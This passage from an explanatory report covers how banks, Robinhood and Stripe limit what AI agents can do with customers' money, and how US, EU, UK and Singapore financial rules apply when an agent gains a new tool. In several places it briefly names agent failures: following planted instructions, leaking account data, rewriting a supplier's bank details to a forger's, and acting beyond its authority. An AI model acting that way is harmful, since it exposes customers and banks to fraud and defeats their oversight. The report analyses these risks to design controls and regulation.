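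Customers have practical reasons to want this access, such as having an agent pay bills on time or move spare cash to an account with a better interest rate. A customer who has no approved way to let an agent do this must either share a password, which is the riskiest method, or do the work by hand. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that 37% of heavy AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing money. Heavy users aren't representative of all bank customers, but the figure suggests that the demand is real.

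Banks also have a financial interest in keeping agents out. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September 2026 that agents could keep moving customers' money to wherever it earned most. US checking accounts paid about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts paid between 3.3% and 5%. Banks use cheap checking deposits to fund loans, and the National Law Review cites an unsourced estimate that agents could cost banks $47 billion a year.

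Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called this fear "completely overdone". According to Pan, Scharf pointed out that customers can already move their money online quickly. But many customers still leave money at 0.1%, and an agent could remove the small effort that stops them from moving it. Some firms that block outside agents are also building their own services. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is developing Smart Cash, which would move customers' cash automatically, and that Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley.

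This interest doesn't make the security argument wrong, since a password gives an agent far more power than it needs to pay one bill. But the argument only supports blocking passwords, not refusing every other way for an agent to pay. A bank that offered a payment connection with strict limits would address much of what both sides object to.

In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have required banks to share customers' data with third parties the customers had authorized. Banking groups sued, and a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule. The bureau is reconsidering it, including whether banks may charge for access. According to the National Law Review, a revised rule that allows fees would give banks an incentive to admit AI agents through an official connection.

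### Read-only connections

Some firms already offer access that limits the harm an agent can do, whatever other tools it has. The simplest form is a read-only connection. If the bank gives the agent a credential that can't start a payment, the agent can't use that credential to move money, even through a browser or a new tool. Citigroup's approved providers work this way, and Schwab plans to offer something similar through MCP.

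IBTimes UK points out that MCP doesn't make a connection read-only. The restriction comes from the permissions Schwab applies. If Schwab only left payment tools off its server's list, a tool it added later could break the limit. That tool still couldn't make payments if the credential itself lacked the right to pay.

A read-only agent can still leak what it reads, and someone who learns a customer's balances and regular payments can write a more convincing fraudulent message.

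### Robinhood's separate account

Robinhood lets an outside agent trade only with money that the customer has put into a dedicated account. It also introduced a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit that only the customer can change (Robinhood, 2026). Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July 2026, according to The Information, compared with 27.7 million customers overall.

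The separation applies to trading but not to information. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the positions, balances, transactions and account numbers in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. By contrast, the virtual card by default gives the agent no access to the main card number or other account information.

Robinhood's trading service started with shares only and has since added options and crypto, the comparison site Finder reports. The agent still can't draw on the customer's other accounts. But some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, according to Robinhood's general disclosures. If an agent's account allowed those strategies, the customer could lose more than the deposit. A firm that relies on a separate account to limit losses therefore has to check whether each new product can create a debt.

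Robinhood customers can choose to approve trades before an agent places them, and the company's page *Put institutional power to work* describes this setting as on by default. They can also let an agent trade without approval. Robinhood states that it doesn't supervise outside agents and that customers bear all the risk of their trades.

### Stripe's single-use credentials

The payments company Stripe limits each purchase separately. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes how an agent asks to spend a specific amount at a specific seller through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. If the customer approves, Link gives the agent a single-use card or token. The agent never sees the customer's real card or bank number. It can't use the credential for anything beyond the approved purchase, even if it follows a planted instruction or gains a new shopping tool.

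This protection depends partly on the customer, who may approve a purchase without reading the request. Stripe currently requires approval for every purchase, but its *Giving agents the ability to pay* says the company plans to let customers set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without asking. A credential issued under such a setting would still limit the amount and the seller, but the customer would not have confirmed the purchase. The wallet can also give agents access to data from the customer's connected financial accounts, according to Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*, so a firm has to restrict that access separately.

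### Applying these limits to supplier payments

The three arrangements prevent different things.

| Arrangement | What a new tool can't do through it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only connection | Move money | The agent sends private data to an outsider |
| Separate account | Trade or pay with money from the customer's other accounts | The agent loses the whole balance, or more if the account can go into debt |
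| Single-use credential | Pay another seller, exceed the approved amount or pay twice | The customer approves the wrong purchase |

The company could use the separate account to enforce Rule 3. Each morning, an employee would top up the account to £20,000, and every payment tool would draw on it. The daily cap would then hold for schedule_payment and run_batch_file without a running total in the agent's software, provided the account has no overdraft and the agent can't top it up. This wouldn't enforce Rule 1, because the agent could still send the full £20,000 to one supplier. A credential for a single payment of up to £5,000 to an approved payee would prevent that.

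None of the three arrangements enforces Rule 2. If the agent has replaced a supplier's account number with a forger's, a payment made with a single-use credential for that supplier may go to the forger, and the amount will be within every limit. Whoever issues the credential has to know who last changed the supplier's details, which is recorded in the company's own ledger.

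## What financial rules require when a system gains a new function

Robinhood and Stripe chose to limit what an agent can spend. Financial law requires some firms to limit every transaction in a similar way, and it requires some firms to review a system before they change it. A transaction limit covers any new tool that makes transactions, even if nobody has noticed the tool. The review requirement can also cover tools that don't make transactions, but somebody has to recognize that a new tool is a change to the system.

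These texts differ in legal force. Laws and regulations bind firms, and a regulator can penalize breaches. Guidance describes what supervisors consider good practice, and supervisors' reports describe what they have seen at firms, but neither normally creates a new duty. Nearly all these texts are written for financial firms, so suppose that a bank now uses the accounts-payable agent and its six tools to pay the bank's own suppliers.

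### A limit on every order

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies whether or not anyone notices a change. It covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires them to "establish, document, and maintain" a system of controls that limits their financial exposure. The SEC charged Knight Capital under this rule.

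The controls must stop an order before it reaches the market if it would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, and orders that look like duplicates. They apply whether a trader, a fixed program or an AI agent produced the order. If a supplier gives a broker's agent a new tool for trading whole baskets of shares, the existing limits apply from the first basket, just as a payment gateway would apply the £5,000 limit to schedule_payment.

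The rule also requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it can't hand over the financial limits. A supplier might build an order limit into a trading tool that runs on an outside server, but if the supplier can change that limit, the broker can't rely on it to comply and needs its own check between the tool and the exchange.

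Brokers must show that their controls work. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, lists periodic tests as an effective practice in *Market Access Rule*. These tests support a certificate that the chief executive must sign each year. The tests cover the broker's controls, so a broker can pass them without knowing how many tools its agents have.

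The rule covers only access to trading in securities on an exchange or a similar trading system, according to the definition in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a copy of the legal text, so it doesn't cover a bank transfer to a supplier. The rule's financial limits also don't check whether a trade serves the user's purpose, so a new tool that buys a modest quantity of the wrong share would pass.

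### Testing before a substantial update

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which governs algorithmic trading by investment firms, adds duties that apply when a trading system changes. Article 5 (*Testing and deployment of trading algorithms systems and strategies* in the UK's legislation archive) requires a firm to set up development and testing methods "prior to the deployment or substantial update" of a trading system, algorithm or strategy. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the same words appear in *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), part of the rulebook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.

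The UK version of the regulation, which opens with *General Organisational Requirements*, requires a person designated by senior management to authorize the deployment and any substantial update of an algorithm that leads to the execution of orders. The firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, and the firm must test this in an environment separate from its live systems. It may use a supplier's test environment but remains fully responsible for the testing.

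Article 11 covers changes to live systems. A designated person must review "any proposed material change to the production environment" before it is made, and the depth of the review must match the size of the change. The firm must also have procedures for telling the traders in charge, the compliance staff and the risk managers about any change in what its systems can do. This duty has no threshold, so it covers small changes too. For each material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

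The regulation requires trading limits as well as change reviews. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must limit the price, value and number of its orders and the positions it may build up. It must count every order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order, which Knight's position limits did not always do. The firm also needs a throttle that disables the system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on. A trading firm in the EU or the UK must therefore both maintain standing limits like those in the US and review changes.

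### Whether a tool on an outside server counts as a change

Suppose an investment firm's trading agent uses a supplier's MCP server, and the supplier adds a tool that cancels and replaces orders in bulk. Nobody at the firm has edited any code, so the firm could argue that its algorithm has not changed and that the supplier has only extended its own product.

The better reading is that the firm has to treat the tool as a change once its agent can call it, because the agent can then do something in the market that nobody has tested. Under Article 4, the firm remains "fully responsible" for its obligations when it buys or outsources the software, and it must know enough about the software to meet them. This is an interpretation of a text that predates agents that fetch their own tool lists.

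The articles on testing and change don't define "substantial" or "material". Adding a tool that looks up an exchange's opening hours probably wouldn't count as either, but adding one that cancels orders in bulk probably would. The firm can only judge this by the tool's effects, so it needs something like an effect label before it can work out which legal duties apply.

Both articles require the work before the change, but a host that reloads its tool list automatically may let the agent call a new tool within minutes. A firm with such a host can meet the requirement only if it withholds new tools until the designated person has approved them. Default deny or a pinned hash would do this, although the regulation mentions neither.

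Neither method helps if the supplier changes the code behind an approved tool without changing its definition. Article 11 covers a "proposed" change, and here nobody at the firm has proposed one or knows there is anything to review. The regulation requires the firm to validate its trading systems every year, which might reveal the change, but by then the agent could have used the altered tool for months.

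### Change management under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is better suited to the accounts-payable agent because it isn't limited to trading. It covers banks, payment firms, insurers and other financial firms. Article 9 requires these firms to have documented change management procedures to ensure that all changes to their information and communication systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". It expressly includes changes to software and security parameters. The procedures are based on a risk assessment, so a small change can get a lighter review, but every change must be recorded.

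The article refers to the firm's systems, but update_payee_account runs on a supplier's server. If the bank's host does not make the tool available to the agent, little changes at the bank. If it does, the bank's payment process gains a function, which seems to fall under a duty that covers all changes. On this reading, the bank must test and approve the change before making the tool available, regardless of when the supplier published it. A bank whose host admits new tools automatically would be making unapproved changes.

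More detailed rules under DORA require a bank to keep the people who approve a change independent of those who request or implement it. Under this separation of duties, a developer who connects the agent to a new server shouldn't also approve the server's tools, and neither should the agent.

DORA also leaves a bank fully responsible when it uses an outside supplier. Under DORA, contracts for critical or important functions must require the supplier to report developments that might materially affect its ability to provide the agreed service. Adding a way to edit payees doesn't make the service worse, so the supplier might not have to report it. The bank would be safer if the contract also required notice of new tools and of changes in what existing tools do.

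### What US supervisors have written about agents

US supervisors have discussed agents directly, but mostly in non-binding documents. In December 2025, FINRA (2025) included a section on AI agents in its annual oversight report for 2026. One listed risk is that agents may "act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". FINRA suggests that brokers consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions, and how to restrict what it can do.

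The section doesn't mention tools that arrive after approval, but the report's advice on suppliers is relevant. FINRA describes keeping an inventory of all services and software components from suppliers, including their versions, as effective practice. It also recommends least privilege for human and non-human accounts. If the inventory lists individual tools, it would help the bank find out which agents can reach update_payee_account. Version numbers are weaker evidence, since Chen and colleagues found tools whose behaviour had changed while the version stayed the same.

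In January 2026, FINRA published a post in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* by Ruppert, its chief regulatory operations officer, that repeats the warning about scope and authority. The post adds that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. From conversations with member firms, FINRA staff identified six types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore, including some that execute trades and some that coordinate actions across several systems.

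Both publications state that they create no new requirements, so a broker doesn't break a rule merely by lacking the inventory FINRA describes. But FINRA's existing rules, which require a reasonably designed system of supervision, apply to brokers that use AI. If an agent used an unreviewed tool to trade outside its authority, FINRA could examine the broker's supervision under those rules.

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance concerns the losses a bank can suffer when it relies on a faulty or misused model. Under one of its principles, a bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider further analysis and review its existing controls. This principle is relevant to an agent that gains a new tool, but it doesn't apply to the bank's agent because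 a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers.

Banks must still manage the risk despite the exclusion. Under the footnote, a bank's own governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, concludes that agents remain subject to the general expectations that apply to banks. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the regulators would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

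The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners issued on 4 November, filled part of the gap. "Super intelligence" is what the US government now calls artificial intelligence. The OCC tells examiners to consider the consequences of a failure and how much authority an agent has, rather than how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple program that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, update_payee_account deserves attention even if it contains little code.

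The framework also comes close to requiring a review of new tools, but does not require one. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may" document what an agent is designed to do, which systems it can access and what actions it could take, both before deployment and "after a material change". The bank may also treat the breadth of an agent's tool access as part of its attack surface, the ways an attacker could reach the bank's systems. Adding a tool that lets an agent rewrite payees' bank details seems to be a material change on any ordinary reading. But documenting the change afterwards would not stop the agent from using the tool in the meantime.

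Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to measure themselves against the framework. Examiners may still use it to decide what to ask. An October Reuters report, published by Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), described questions that three US regulators were already asking. Two people familiar with the matter said the regulators wanted to know what limits banks place on agents and whether the banks can audit agents' decisions. The regulators also asked what prevents agents from exceeding their authority. A bank that can't list its agents' current tools would struggle to answer these questions.

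### Singapore and the United Kingdom

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on managing AI risk for all financial institutions. The draft covers AI agents. It would have institutions keep an inventory of their AI, assess the risk of each use, and manage changes to the AI throughout its life.

MAS guidelines don't have the force of law, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it judges the firm's risk management. The consultation closed at the end of January 2026, and MAS proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt after issuing the final version, so that period would end in 2027 at the earliest. A bank in Singapore could meanwhile use the draft to guide its inventory, but it would have to decide how detailed the inventory should be. An inventory with one line for the accounts-payable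 agent would not change when the agent gained update_payee_account.

UK supervisors have relied mainly on existing rules. In September 2025, the FCA said it didn't plan extra regulations for AI and pointed to existing requirements, including those that make named senior managers accountable for their part of a firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has had principles for model risk in effect since May 2024. They apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles call for an inventory of models and revalidation after significant changes. They could cover the agent's language model, but a tool that edits a supplier's record is not itself a model.

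More recently, the Bank of England was among the supervisors pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of advances in AI, according to the same Reuters report. Recovery plans help a bank after something has gone wrong, but they don't determine who must approve a new tool. Regulation 2017/589 is binding on UK firms that use trading algorithms, but it doesn't cover the bank's accounts-payable agent, which doesn't trade.

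### The rules applied to update_payee_account

The table shows how each text applies when the bank's agent first gets update_payee_account, assuming the bank operates in the country concerned.

| Text | Legal force | What triggers it | Who is responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule (US) | Binding | An order for securities. Changing a payee's details isn't one, so the rule doesn't apply | The broker, for its orders | For orders: documented controls, regular reviews and a yearly certificate from the chief executive |
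| Regulation 2017/589 (EU and UK) | Binding | A substantial update or material change in algorithmic trading. A tool for supplier records is outside it | The investment firm, including for software it buys | For trading: test methods, and a record of when each change happened, who made and approved it, and what it was |
| DORA (EU) | Binding | Any change to the bank's systems, which on the reading above includes admitting the tool | The bank, even though the supplier runs the tool | Records of the risk assessment, tests, approval and verification |
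| Model-risk guidance (US) | Guidance | None, because it excludes agents | The bank, under its general risk management | None specified for agents |
| OCC framework (US) | Guidance for examiners | A material change to the agent | The bank, through the person it makes accountable for the agent | No required records. Examiners may look for a description of permitted actions and the systems the agent can reach |
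| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | Draft guidance | A change to an AI system or its use | The financial institution | An up-to-date inventory, a risk assessment and change records |
| Model-risk principles (UK) | Supervisory expectations | A significant change to a model, which a new tool may not be | The bank and an accountable senior manager | A model inventory and validation records |
| FINRA's report and post (US) | Observations | None | The broker, under existing supervision rules | None required. FINRA suggests tracking agents' actions and listing suppliers' software |

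Only DORA imposes a binding duty that clearly applies to update_payee_account. The two trading rules are more exact about limits and tests, but they don't cover supplier payments. Extending the market access rule to bank transfers wouldn't solve the problem, because the tool moves no money and a later payment to a forged account can be within every limit.

By contrast, a standing limit on the bank's account would limit payments made with schedule_payment even if nobody had reviewed the tool. Limits are therefore more dependable protection against new ways to pay, but tools that change the records a payment check relies on need review before they are admitted. A bank outside the EU that wants this review will have to write much of the requirement into its own policies and contracts.

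### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can use existing tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of issuing rules. FINRA likewise says it intends its rules to be technology neutral, meaning that they apply whatever technology a firm uses.

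The SEC wrote the market access rule years before language models could call tools, and the rule covers an agent's orders without amendment. A law that listed kinds of AI agent could miss new kinds, just as a permission rule that names send_payment could miss a new payment tool. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC has long taken a technology-neutral approach. Under that approach, a bank can spend more effort on an agent that moves money than on one that drafts memos, without waiting for the OCC to classify either.

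Critics reply that neutral wording can leave a bank without an answer. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the April guidance left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The OCC's later framework describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, so two banks could treat the same new tool differently without either violating a requirement. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC itself says controls developed for older technology may not adequately address the risks of agents.

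The clearest example is a supplier changing software that a firm already uses. Software once changed mainly when a firm installed a new release, which it could test first. Steptoe reads the OCC's framework as recognizing that a single validation may not be enough when a third party's changes can alter how a system behaves. The law firm Polsinelli, cited in PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, warns that a supplier can add AI features or agents under a contract signed before they existed. It recommends that banks approve material changes and consider contract terms requiring suppliers to give notice of them.

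The case for existing rules is therefore strong where a rule limits an act, such as sending an order, and weaker where it depends on somebody noticing a change. Regulators could fix much of that weakness without a separate AI law by stating that a system has changed whenever it gains a new way to move money, alter payment records or disclose customers' data, and that the firm must approve the new ability before the system can use it. Because this rule would be based on effects, it would apply equally to an agent, an ordinary program and a supplier's update.
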